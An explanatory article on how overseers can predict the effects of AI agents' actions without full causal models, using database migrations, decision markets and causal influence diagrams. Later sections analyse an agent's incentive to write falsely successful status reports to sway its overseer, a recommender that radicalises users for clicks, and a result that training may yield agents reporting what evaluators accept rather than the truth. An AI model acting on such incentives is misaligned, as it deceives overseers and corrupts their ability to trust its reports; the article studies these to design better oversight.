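# Reasoning about the downstream effects of an agent's decisions without full causal models

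## What a full causal model provides and what an overseer has instead

The downstream effects of a decision are the changes it causes in the world, directly or through later events. The standard tool for predicting them is a causal model, which describes which things influence which others, and how. AI agents carry out tasks by acting on live computer systems, and someone has to predict the effects of their actions to decide which ones to let through. The overseer is the person or system that approves, blocks, scores or audits those actions. Overseers almost never have a complete causal model of the system the agent acts on, so they depend on methods that don't require one.

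Suppose a coding agent at a company that runs many databases has written a migration, a change to the structure of a database already in use, and an overseer must approve or postpone it. The code is valid and does what the engineers requested, but it might cause an outage several days later. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a valid migration silently drops a rule that keeps two tables consistent and that other services depend on. The harm comes one or two steps after the action. Some harms are faster, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an agent's mistake that led to a 30-hour outage. An overseer can recognise a deletion from the command itself more easily than they can foresee a delayed outage, which requires some model of what follows.

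Delayed outages of this kind do happen. Migrations at the software platform GitHub often take weeks, and GitHub (2021) reported that renaming a table, the last step of one migration, locked up many of the database copies that answer read requests, in an incident that lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. GitHub (2012) traced downtime to a "rather innocuous" migration that put more load on the database than its staff had seen during such work. Load can also bring a database down without any migration. GitHub's *An update on recent service disruptions* (2022) describes a failure of more than five hours during peak traffic. An overseer who wants to know what a migration will do therefore has to separate its effect from the effect of load.

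### The parts of a causal model

A variable is anything that can take different values. The example needs only three: load (light or heavy), decision (migrate or postpone) and outage within the following week (yes or no). A causal graph joins variables with arrows from cause to effect. One arrow runs from decision to outage. Another runs from load to outage, because heavily loaded databases fail more often, and a third runs from load to decision, because engineers prefer to migrate lightly loaded databases. Load is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that can make the two correlated even when neither affects the other.

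The mechanisms are the rules by which each variable responds to its causes, and they specify how strong each effect is, which the graph does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that a graph contains strictly less information than the corresponding equations because it omits the form of each dependence. The last component is chance factors, which are all the influences from outside the model, such as a failing disk or a sudden burst of traffic.

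*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a full causal model as a structural causal model with four components: background variables (the chance factors), variables that the model explains, functions that determine each explained variable's value from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

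With such a model, one can calculate the result of an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside. An intervention is written do(a), so do(migrate) means that someone imposes the migration whatever the load. To represent this, one replaces the decision's usual mechanism with the constant "migrate" and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This removes the arrow from load to decision on the graph.

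### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2018): association (what goes with what?), intervention (what happens if we act?) and counterfactuals (what would have happened had we acted otherwise?). An overseer who reads a log of past migrations learns about association, but deciding whether to approve or postpone the next one requires answering a question about intervention. An auditor who investigates an outage afterwards usually needs to answer a counterfactual question.

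Each level requires more knowledge than the one below. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), a joint probability distribution is enough for association, and one can estimate it from passive observation. Intervention requires a graph whose arrows stand for causes rather than correlations, and counterfactuals require the underlying deterministic relationships.

The answers can differ widely, as in this invented example. Suppose the company has 1,000 databases, half of them under heavy load. Engineers have migrated 80% of the lightly loaded ones and 20% of the heavily loaded ones, and postponed the rest. Only load influences both their decisions and the outages.

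| Load | Decision | Databases | Outage rate | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Migrate | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Light | Postpone | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Heavy | Migrate | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Heavy | Postpone | 400 | 20% | 80 |

The association in the log makes migrating look safer. Engineers migrated 500 databases, and 20 + 40 = 60 of them (12%) had an outage. They postponed the migration on the other 500, and 2 + 80 = 82 of those (16.4%) had one.

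Now for intervention. If the overseer imposed the migration everywhere, the 500 lightly loaded databases would fail at 5% and the 500 heavily loaded ones at 40%:

P(outage | do(migrate)) = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

If the overseer postponed everywhere, the same two halves would fail at 2% and 20%:

P(outage | do(postpone)) = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

Migrating roughly doubles the outage rate overall and raises it at both levels of load. Migrated databases still have the lower outage rate in the log because the engineers were careful about which ones they migrated. Four in five of those were quiet databases that would seldom have failed anyway, while four in five of the postponed ones were already under strain. The calculation corrects for this by weighting the outage rate at each load by that load's share of all databases, rather than its share of the migrated or postponed ones.

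Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical case with the same reversal. In it, doctors give a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only people with natural resistance to the disease show. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody received it.

Counterfactual questions require still more information. Suppose a heavily loaded database had an outage after a migration, and an auditor wants to know whether it would have failed anyway. The failure rates for such databases, 40% after a migration and 20% after a postponement, are not enough to answer this. Suppose also that a number U, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, represents all the chance factors, and that the database fails after a migration when U is below 0.40 and after a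 postponement when U is below 0.20. In an introduction to causal models for AI safety, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues divide the calculation into three steps. The first uses the evidence to update beliefs about the chance factors. Here, the outage implies that U was below 0.40. The second changes the decision to "postpone", and the third predicts the outcome with the updated beliefs. Half of the values below 0.40 are also below 0.20, so the probability that the database would have failed anyway is 50%.

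A second version of the model differs only in that a heavily loaded database fails after a postponement when U is above 0.80. The graph is the same and the two rates are still 40% and 20%, so no experiment that compares outage rates could distinguish this version from the previous one. But no value of U is both below 0.40 and above 0.80, so the probability that the database would have failed anyway is zero, and the auditor should attribute the outage to the migration.

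### Why nobody has the full model

A full causal model is a reasonable aim in a few sciences. Bareinboim and colleagues mention molecular biology and Newtonian physics, where a researcher who knows the mechanisms can simulate them and calculate any effect. They consider the attempt to arrive at a fully specified model "essentially hopeless" in many other settings, where people can observe and experiment only a little. They expect the most difficulty with complex phenomena that involve human beings.

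Even in software, all of which people wrote, the effect of a command depends on the state of the running system. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), a test of AI models on live databases by a company that sells database tools, lists several ways valid commands cause outages. A structural change to a table may have to wait for a slow reporting query, and every new query on that table then waits behind the change. An index, a structure that speeds up searches, may look unused on the main server while a copy of the database relies on it for heavy traffic, because each server counts only its own use. Dropping a table takes milliseconds on a laboratory copy with 128 rows, but dropping one of 5.1 tebibytes can stall the servers that replicate it. A full model would have to include the queries other people are running at that moment and the size and role of every machine involved. GitHub's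 engineers, for whom migrations were routine, still described the 2021 deadlock as a novel failure mode.

The effects of a decision are harder to predict when firms and customers react to it. In Pearl's example, a company considering doubling a price cannot predict the result from its sales records, because customers may respond differently than they did when the price rose in the past. An agent that sends offers, changes prices or reassigns work faces this difficulty with almost every action.

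Collecting more data of the same kind does not close the gap. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level leave some questions at the next level open. ("Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.) In one of their examples, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients in a set of records recover, so treatment and recovery are statistically independent. Any number of such records would fit two different worlds equally well. In the first, the treatment does nothing. In the second, a quarter of all patients would recover only if treated, but none of them ordinarily receives the treatment. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first world and raise it to 75% in the second.

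The theorem does not rule out inference from data combined with some causal knowledge. The migration example combined rates from the log with a causal graph, which gave the reason for splitting those rates by load.

### What a partial model may lack

A partial causal model is any description of causes and effects that lacks one or more parts of the full model. "Semi-causal" would be an unclear name for such a model because the word has no agreed definition. In quantum theory, *Causal and localizable quantum operations* applies it to operations that allow signals to pass between two parties in at most one direction. In image modelling, it names a shape of pixel neighbourhood, as in *An improved method for model selection based on Information Criteria*. *Language Models are General-Purpose Interfaces* (2022) introduces a "semi-causal language model", a neural network design. It is more informative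 to state which of four possible parts is missing.

- Variables. If the company never recorded load, the overseer has only the figures of 12% and 16.4%, and neither gives any warning. One use of causal graphs, according to the blog post *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), is to work out which variables an analyst needs and does not have. Where nobody can obtain them, bounds give the range of effects that the data still permit, the approach of *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025).

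- Arrows. The overseer may not know whether the billing service reads the table that the agent wants to change. The usual remedy is to hold several rival theories, each with a probability. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) gives a formal justification: a decision maker who meets standard conditions for consistent choice behaves as if she held probabilities over causal models. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent revises such probabilities by acting and observing part of what follows.

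- Strengths. Here the arrows are known and the rates are not. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018), in *Playing against Nature*, let the decision maker start from beliefs about the rates, act on them and update them after each outcome. A forward model, which predicts what follows from a situation and a candidate action, can learn the strengths from logged actions. Some conclusions need no strengths at all: Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, derive criteria for an agent's incentives that one can check on the graph alone.

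- The distribution of chance factors. This gap matters more to the auditor than to the overseer who approves migrations. A randomised experiment can measure the average effect of migrating without any knowledge of U, but the question of whether one particular database would have failed anyway stays open, and bounds are again the main recourse.

An overseer of a real agent usually faces several of these gaps at once, and some methods don't try to fill them one by one. A forecaster can give a conditional forecast, such as the probability of an outage if the agent migrates, without drawing a causal graph. A gate lets an action run or sends it back based on its predicted consequences. Developers can also train an agent to limit its side effects in general, including effects on variables nobody thought to list.

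## When a forecast conditional on an action gives the action's effect

A conditional forecast, written P(outcome | action), is the probability of an outcome given an action, and it is the easiest thing for an overseer to obtain. In the migration log, the forecast probability of an outage after a migration was 12%, but the probability would be 22.5% if someone imposed the migration everywhere. The two differ because the forecast left out load, the confounder.

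Among heavily loaded databases, the log's rate of 40% is also the rate an overseer would get by imposing the migration. In general, P(outcome | action, what the forecaster knows) equals P(outcome | do(action), what the forecaster knows) as long as the forecaster's knowledge includes every common cause of the action and the outcome. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, prove this for a forecaster who observes all the direct causes of the action, then relax the requirement so that a cause affecting only the action can stay hidden. For example, if an engineer sometimes tosses a coin to decide whether to migrate, the log doesn't have to record the toss.

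The forecaster should also use only information available at the time of the decision. If an analyst compares only databases that had equally long queues of waiting queries an hour later, the comparison misses part of the migration's harm, because migrations do harm partly by lengthening queues.

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the condition with a simplified football match. A player near the goal and the goalkeeper are each healthy with probability one half. The player shoots only when healthy, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper isn't. A coach who cannot see the player's health knows from match records that half of all close shots score. But if the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would score, because half of those players would be unwell. If the coach overrules a player who has chosen to hold back, the chance of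 a goal is zero, because the player holds back only when unwell. An overseer who overrules an engineer's decision to postpone faces a similar problem, because the engineer may have had a reason that nobody wrote down.

### Learning from one's own trials and from other people's logs

Schulte and Poupart argue that a reinforcement learning agent, which tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, usually meets the condition. The agent chooses based on its inputs, perhaps with a random number added, and has access to those inputs when it learns, so a hidden feature of the world can influence its choice only through something it observed. The player in the example knows their own health, so for them the chance of scoring is one half whether they look at past shots or consider taking one now.

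A log of other people's actions may omit things those people saw. Schulte and Poupart describe a driving agent that learns from drone footage, which shows where the cars were but not their tail lights. The drivers braked partly in response to the tail lights in front of them, which are also related to the risk of an accident. The agent therefore sees braking and its results without one of the reasons for braking. Records of Go games don't have this problem because everyone can see the whole board.

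Learning from one's own trials can fail too, if the agent doesn't know what drives its choices. Schulte and Poupart cite Bareinboim's example of a casino gambler whose bets depend on how drunk he is. They consider such hidden influences unlikely for a computer program, because its interface defines what can influence its output. This suggests that an overseer should store the complete input an AI agent receives before each action. Even so, if a human reviewer blocked some actions for reasons missing from that record, the actions that went ahead are again a selected group.

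### Two ways to correct a log

If the log includes the confounder, an analyst can correct for it. The first method, adjustment, is the averaging over loads that gave 22.5% for the migration. In general, with y for the outcome, a for the action and z for the confounder:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, z) × P(z), summed over the values of z

The second method reweights the cases instead. Engineers migrated heavily loaded databases only 20% of the time, so each such case in the log has to stand for five databases. They migrated lightly loaded ones 80% of the time, so each of those stands for 1.25. In general, every case in which action a occurred receives a weight of one over the probability that its action was chosen in those circumstances:

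P(y | do(a)) ≈ (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / P(a | zᵢ), summed over the cases in which action a occurred

Here N is the number of all logged cases, and yᵢ is 1 if case i had an outage and 0 if it didn't.

| Load | Databases migrated | Probability of migration | Weight | Outages | Weighted outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20 | 25 |
| Heavy | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 40 | 200 |

The weighted outages add up to 225 out of 1,000 databases, or 22.5% again. For postponement, the same procedure gives 2 × 5 + 80 × 1.25 = 110 outages, or 11%.

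Adjustment requires the outage rate in every group, which is hard to estimate when there are many confounders and few cases in each group, whereas weighting requires only the probability of the action that was taken. If software makes the choice and records that probability each time, the analyst doesn't need to know which circumstances influenced the choice.

Neither method can estimate an action's effect under conditions where the action was never taken. If engineers had never migrated a heavily loaded database, averaging would have no outage rate to use for that group, and weighting would require dividing one by zero. Rare actions also make the weighted estimate unstable. One more outage among the migrated databases under heavy load would raise it by half a percentage point, four times as much as one under light load.

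### Plans with many steps

An agent's work usually consists of many actions. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the general formula for weighting a logged sequence of actions. The ratio for each step is the probability that the new plan would choose the logged action, divided by the probability with which the original decision maker chose it. The weight of the whole sequence is the product of these ratios.

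Suppose a plan specifies ten actions in a row, and the agent that produced the log took each of those actions with probability one half. The chance that a logged sequence follows the plan is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Sequences that depart from the plan at any step get a weight of zero, and the rest get a weight of 1,024. Out of 10,240 logged sequences, about ten should match the plan. If one of those ten included an outage, the analyst would estimate the risk at 10%, and if two did, at 20%. For a plan of twenty steps, only about one sequence in a million would match.

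Researchers call this problem the "curse of horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. Under some additional assumptions, the estimate's variance grows at least exponentially with the horizon. Later actions can't have caused an earlier outcome, so one can weight each outcome only by the actions that came before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance and derives conditions under which it does. This weighting doesn't help with an outage that appears only after the last step, because all ten actions came before it.

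*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes weighting individual situations instead of whole sequences, which removes the long product. Each weight compares how often the plan would reach a given situation and take a given action with how often that happened in the log. Many routes can lead to the same situation, so a sequence that departs from the plan can still be informative. The frequencies are hard to find because they depend on how the system moves from one situation to the next, which the analyst typically doesn't know and has to estimate from the same log.

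### Betting on the results of a choice

People can forecast the results of a decision that nobody has made before, even though no log covers it. A prediction market pools their forecasts by letting them trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run one such market for each option in a choice. The bets in each market stand only if the decision maker picks that option. Otherwise the traders get their money back. Hanson called government by this method futarchy.

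Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) tries to extract the same information from ordinary markets. It estimates that the candidate Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning an election by about 10 percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The method divides one price movement by another. For example, if news raised the chance that Platner would withdraw by 20 points and the chance of a Democratic victory by 2 points, then moving from no chance of withdrawal to certainty would raise the chance of victory by 2/20, or 10 points. As the post notes, this works only if the news did not also change the party's prospects in some other way. Decision markets would directly give the chance of victory if Platner withdrew and if he stayed, but the difference between these conditional probabilities may not equal the effect of withdrawing.

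People have disputed for more than twenty years whether one can act on such prices. Hanson himself raised the problem in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, and called it "decision selection bias". If traders think that the deciders will use information the traders lack, the prices may contradict what the traders themselves believe about the options. *Decision Selection Bias*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Traders believe that dismissal is better on average, but they expect the board to keep the executive only when that is the better choice. The share price conditional on keeping the executive can then be higher than the price conditional on dismissal. Hanson designed the example as a worst case and considers the problem rare.

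*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which nobody has private information. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and the winner of a US election has no influence on whether a nuclear attack follows, so electing either candidate would leave the probability of an attack at 2/7. But the fate of North Korea's leader is connected with both the election result and the attack, so the probability is 1/3 given that one candidate wins and 1/4 given that the other does. Traders who price the contracts correctly will make the second candidate look safer.

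Anders_H considered adjusting for the confounder with additional markets, as one would with load, but the number of markets doubles with every yes-or-no confounder, so ten confounders would require 1,024 markets for each option. Traders might also disagree about what the confounders are. The post also proposed committing in advance to whichever option the market favours, so that only the market could influence the decision.

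### The two-coin experiment

The blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional markets yield only conditional probabilities. In 2025, Dynomight devised a case in which market prices determine the decision and still mislead. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that never does. A day before the market closes, everyone learns which kind coin B is. At the close, someone flips the coin with the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are void.

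Before that day, A is the slightly better choice. But a trader can still profit by buying B at 80 cents. If B always lands heads, its price rises, B is chosen over A, and the trader collects a dollar. If B never lands heads, its price collapses, A is chosen, and the trader gets the 80 cents back. The trader therefore gains 20 cents with probability 59% and otherwise breaks even. The same reasoning applies at any price below a dollar.

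Bolton Bailey ran this market on the forecasting site Manifold. B's price rose to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user created derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the gap, but the gap remained.

That the price stopped short of a dollar is easy to explain if traders allowed for mistakes. Suppose the market picks the wrong coin with probability α after the reveal. A trader who pays U for B breaks even when

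U = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

U is one dollar with no mistakes and about 90 cents with mistakes 14% of the time. If α is one half, the choice of coin is independent of B's nature, and U falls to its unbiased value of 59 cents.

A price of 90 cents was reasonable as a conditional forecast, because B would nearly always land heads in the cases where anyone flipped it. It was wrong as an estimate of what would happen if someone chose B before the reveal, because B's nature affected both the choice and the outcome, as load did in the migration log. Dynomight concluded that futarchy "does not work in general" unless its defenders name the extra assumptions that would rule out such cases.

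The newsletter's author thought the setup was too artificial to support such a strong conclusion. People making real decisions rarely know the exact odds, or that the crucial fact will emerge just before the deadline. The author compared the flaw to gerrymandering, which a system of government has to guard against but can survive.

### Hanson's reply and the case for random decisions

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that B's price was biased and attributed the bias to the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides. In Bailey's market, the reveal came before the close, so the prices were sound by the time it closed. Dynomight had already acknowledged this and described a second version, in which a random draw each day closes the market, reveals B's nature or does neither, with closing and revealing equally likely. If traders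 expect B to win when the market closes without a reveal, B is worth about 74 cents (0.59 divided by 0.795), and the bias lasts until the decision, so the market would flip B, the worse coin.

Hanson accepted that this version also misleads. His remedy was to open a fresh market shortly before every moment at which someone could decide, and to let traders bet on waiting as well as on either coin. Waiting to learn more then has its own price, so it no longer inflates the price of B. He also repeated two older recommendations, to let people with inside information trade and to announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand. These measures seem adequate for a decision that one body makes at a fixed time. They are harder to apply when the decider keeps learning things that traders can't see, or might reconsider at any moment.

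A more radical objection is that the market can itself create the confounder. Suppose a proposed monument would lower national welfare by 5 points, and the economy is equally likely to be strong, with welfare at 100, or weak, with welfare at 50. If traders come to believe that monuments win approval in good times, those with good news about the economy will bet on the approval side, which makes approval more likely in good times. Suppose the market then approves the monument 80% of the time in a strong economy and 20% of the time in a weak one. Expected welfare is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45 = 85 given approval and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 given rejection. The market favours the monument by 25 points, although building it lowers welfare by 5.

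The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the 80% and 20% figures. If prices just before the decision already reflect all the news about the economy, approval reveals nothing more and the gap disappears. Hanson's defence depends on that happening. The objection is stronger when traders hold scattered information that prices don't fully reflect, which is also when a market would be most useful.

Random decisions avoid the dispute, because a coin toss has no common cause with the outcome. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a supporting theorem by Chen and colleagues (2011), that a decision market gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a rule that always picks the option with the best forecast does not always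 reward honesty, whatever scoring method is used.

The scoring rule that makes this work uses the same weighting method. If the decision maker picks an option that had a 10% chance of being picked, the forecaster's score for that option is multiplied by ten. On average, forecasters earn what they would have earned if every option had been tried. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) uses such a rule for choosing among public projects.

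*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that randomness means the decision maker must sometimes carry out an option that the forecasts rate as worse. Making that chance very small reduces this problem but produces enormous weights, which make payments highly variable and expose whoever funds the market to large possible losses. Forecasters who report at the same time, without seeing each other's reports, are a partial exception. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* finds that, under certain technical conditions, they can have the right incentives even if the decision follows from their reports with no randomness.

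Another design lets bets count only when the decision is random. In a discussion under *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw*, Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die and returning everyone's money unless one particular number comes up. If the choice between the two coins were then made at random, A would be worth 60 cents before the reveal and B 59. But this works only if the decision maker agrees to it, and someone who wants to know the effects of a lawsuit by Apple can't commit Apple to rolling dice. The design also ties up traders' money in bets that seldom count, which discourages them from correcting a manipulated price.

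Hanson has suggested a less harmful rule, which is to randomly reject 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have accepted. Declining a change usually does less harm than making a bad one. The rule improves the estimates for leaving things as they are, but the estimates for adopting a change may stay biased.

### Evidential and causal choice

The dispute has a counterpart in decision theory. Evidential decision theory judges each action by P(outcome | action), while causal decision theory uses P(outcome | do(action)). The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average and people who take both receive $11,000, so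 evidential theory recommends taking one. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box and the open box adds $1,000 either way. Price (2011) describes the problem as an apparent conflict between choosing by causes and choosing only by evidence. Decision markets estimate P(outcome | action). Anders_H takes the causal side and regards this as an error, but an evidential theorist need not. For an ordinary approval, the two theories agree if the overseer knows all the common causes of the decision and the outcome, because the two probabilities are then the same.

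### Asking a forecaster "what happens if I approve this?"

An AI forecaster can make the same substitution as a market. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes a question put to the model Claude Opus 5 about a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% probability of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the pause became law, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that only a severe shock could get it passed and that such a shock would also make heavy damage likely. It did not attribute the higher probability to the pause itself, but a policymaker who saw only the two percentages would have wrongly concluded that the pause would make a disaster more likely.

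FutureSearch's remedy is to restrict the question and reword it. It asks for a specific decision-maker who supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. It prompts the model to imagine being in the room advising this person, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical, including other people's reactions. The company judges from the model's reasoning that this works about as well as a very good human adviser. It reports no comparison with the results of randomised decisions, which would be a more convincing test, and it did not fix the forecast about the pause.

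Approving a migration fits these restrictions fairly well, but the wording of the request matters there too. Suppose an overseer asks how likely an outage is "if I approve this" but doesn't mention the database's load. A forecaster familiar with past approvals will infer that the load is probably light and answer 12%. If the load is heavy, the correct answer is 40% for approving, compared with 20% for postponing. The overseer should therefore pass on everything that will influence the decision, including any objection from the engineer or the agent, and ask for the probability of an outage under each option, along with the reasoning. If that reasoning includes "if they approved it, it must have been safe", the forecaster has treated the decision as evidence.

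Timing can mislead in the same way. If the overseer asks for a forecast on Monday but will check the load on Thursday before deciding, the forecaster will assume that an approval means Thursday's reading was good. This is the same problem as with coin B. The overseer can avoid it by asking after the reading or by treating "wait until Thursday" as a third option.

Where the stakes are low, the overseer can also make some decisions at random and record the probability of each choice. The resulting log can be analysed without guessing about confounders. In the invented example, migrating a lightly loaded database instead of postponing the migration raises the outage risk by 3 percentage points, while migrating a heavily loaded one raises it by 20. An overseer would therefore probably randomise only the lightly loaded cases, and the log would contain no random trials of the migrations most likely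 to cause an outage.

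## What a causal graph shows without numbers

A causal graph alone can rule out certain reasons for an agent to influence something, and can sometimes show whether an action raises or lowers a risk. Neither use requires outage rates, logs or trials, and an overseer can draw the graph before anyone has trained the agent.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks an agent's choices and goals. Squares are decision nodes, the variables the agent sets. Diamonds are utility nodes, the quantities that the agent's design or training rewards, such as a score. Circles are chance nodes, which cover all other variables (Everitt and colleagues call them structure nodes). An arrow from a variable into a decision, called an information link, shows that the agent can observe that variable before it chooses. All other arrows run from cause to effect.

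Suppose an agent has carried out a database migration and now writes a status report for its overseer. The report is the decision. The result of the migration is a chance node, and so is the overseer's belief about how well the agent did. The agent's score is the utility. The agent can see the result, the report influences the belief, and the belief sets the score:

result → report → belief → score

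### Three tests

A policy is a rule for choosing a decision based on what the agent observes, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. Everitt and colleagues use these ideas to define three properties that a variable X can have in a diagram with one decision, and each property has its own test.

| Property | Meaning | Path to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Value of control | The agent could expect more utility if it could also set X directly | From X to a utility node, ignoring useless information links |
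| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, changing X would sometimes change the decision | From X to the decision, ignoring useless information links |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision's effect on X matters for the agent's utility | From the decision through X to a utility node |

An information link is useless if the observed variable carries no further information about the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations.

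All three tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the strengths of the arrows, and completeness means that if the path exists, the incentive is present for some strengths. X has value of control if the power to set it would help the agent. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy depends on X, so a missing path guarantees that at least one optimal policy does not depend on it. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the decision can affect utility by way of X.

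If the graph lacks the relevant path, the incentive is ruled out, but an existing path shows only that the incentive is possible. Because the tests for these paths are complete, the graph alone cannot rule out any more incentives than they do.

### The tests applied to the status report

The overseer's belief lies on the path from the report to the score, so an instrumental control incentive is possible. Suppose the overseer believes every report and gives one point for a success and none for a failure. An optimal agent will then always report a success, and it gains by influencing the belief. If the overseer ignored status reports, the agent would gain nothing.

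Once the report is written, the result of the migration has no further effect on the score, so the information link from the result to the report is useless. Without that link, no path leads from the result to the report, so there is no response incentive on the result. At least one optimal agent would write the same report whether the migration had succeeded or failed.

Now suppose the overseer also inspects the database, which adds an arrow from the result to the belief. The result then matters to the score even after the agent has written the report, so a response incentive becomes possible. One would exist, for example, if the overseer marked down reports that contradicted the inspection. The agent would also benefit from being able to change the result, but the report comes too late to do that. The result therefore has value of control but no instrumental control incentive. The agent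 may still have an incentive to influence the belief.

To remove this incentive, the designer could have software set the score by comparing the report with an automatic log. The report would still change the overseer's belief, but the agent would gain nothing from the change. Everitt and colleagues propose a similar redesign for a system that recommends posts. If the system is rewarded for clicks, it may gain by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. This works only if the predictions leave out the influence of earlier posts. Path-specific training objectives generalise this idea by ignoring an action's effects along chosen paths.

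### From an incentive to behaviour

The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is. The status report's graph is the same whether the overseer's belief moves the score by a hundredth of a point or determines it entirely. Carey (2024) also says in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the graph allows one.

A trained system may also act for reasons other than those its training rewarded. In one experiment with the video game CoinRun, training rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to illustrate a test of intention, in which an outcome is guaranteed to see whether the agent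 changes its behaviour. If the agent had been travelling to get the coin, it would have had no reason to go on. An overseer could likewise tell the report-writing agent that its score is already final and see whether the report changes.

This test can mislead because it assumes that the tester and the agent share the same causal picture. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added to the prompt that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would know how to make the explosive.

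In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. One agent might report what it believes, while another reports whatever human evaluators would accept as true. The diagram of the training setup is the same for both agents, and both do equally well in training if the evaluators judge correctly there. They can still differ later on questions that the evaluators get wrong.

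### Plus and minus signs

People who don't know how strong an effect is often know its direction. Qualitative probabilistic networks, which Wellman introduced in 1990, record the direction as a sign on each arrow. For yes-or-no variables, a plus on the arrow from A to B means that

P(B | A, x) − P(B | not A, x) ≥ 0

for every combination x of B's other direct causes. A minus reverses the inequality. A question mark means that the direction varies or that nobody knows it.

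Renooij and van der Gaag (2013), in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution*, give the rules for combining signs. Along a path, signs multiply, so a plus and a minus give a minus, and two minuses give a plus. Where parallel paths meet, matching signs give the same sign, but a plus and a minus give a question mark.

In the migration example, migrating raises the risk of an outage (plus), heavy load also raises it (plus), and heavy load makes engineers less likely to migrate (minus). If someone imposes the migration, only the plus from migration to outage matters, so the overseer can conclude that migrating raises the risk without knowing any rates. But if the overseer reads in the log that engineers migrated a database, this is also evidence that its load was not heavy (minus). Heavy load makes an outage more likely (plus), so the path through load has a minus sign overall, which conflicts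 with the direct plus. The signs alone therefore don't determine whether the log will show more or fewer outages among migrated databases than among the others. In the example it showed fewer, even though migrating raises the risk.

Signs can also leave an effect ambiguous when the numbers make it obvious. Load raises the outage risk directly but also lowers it by discouraging migrations, so its overall effect gets a question mark. In the log, 4.4% of lightly loaded databases had an outage, compared with 24% of heavily loaded ones. The engineers' caution offset only a small part of load's direct effect, but signs show only the direction of each effect, not its size.

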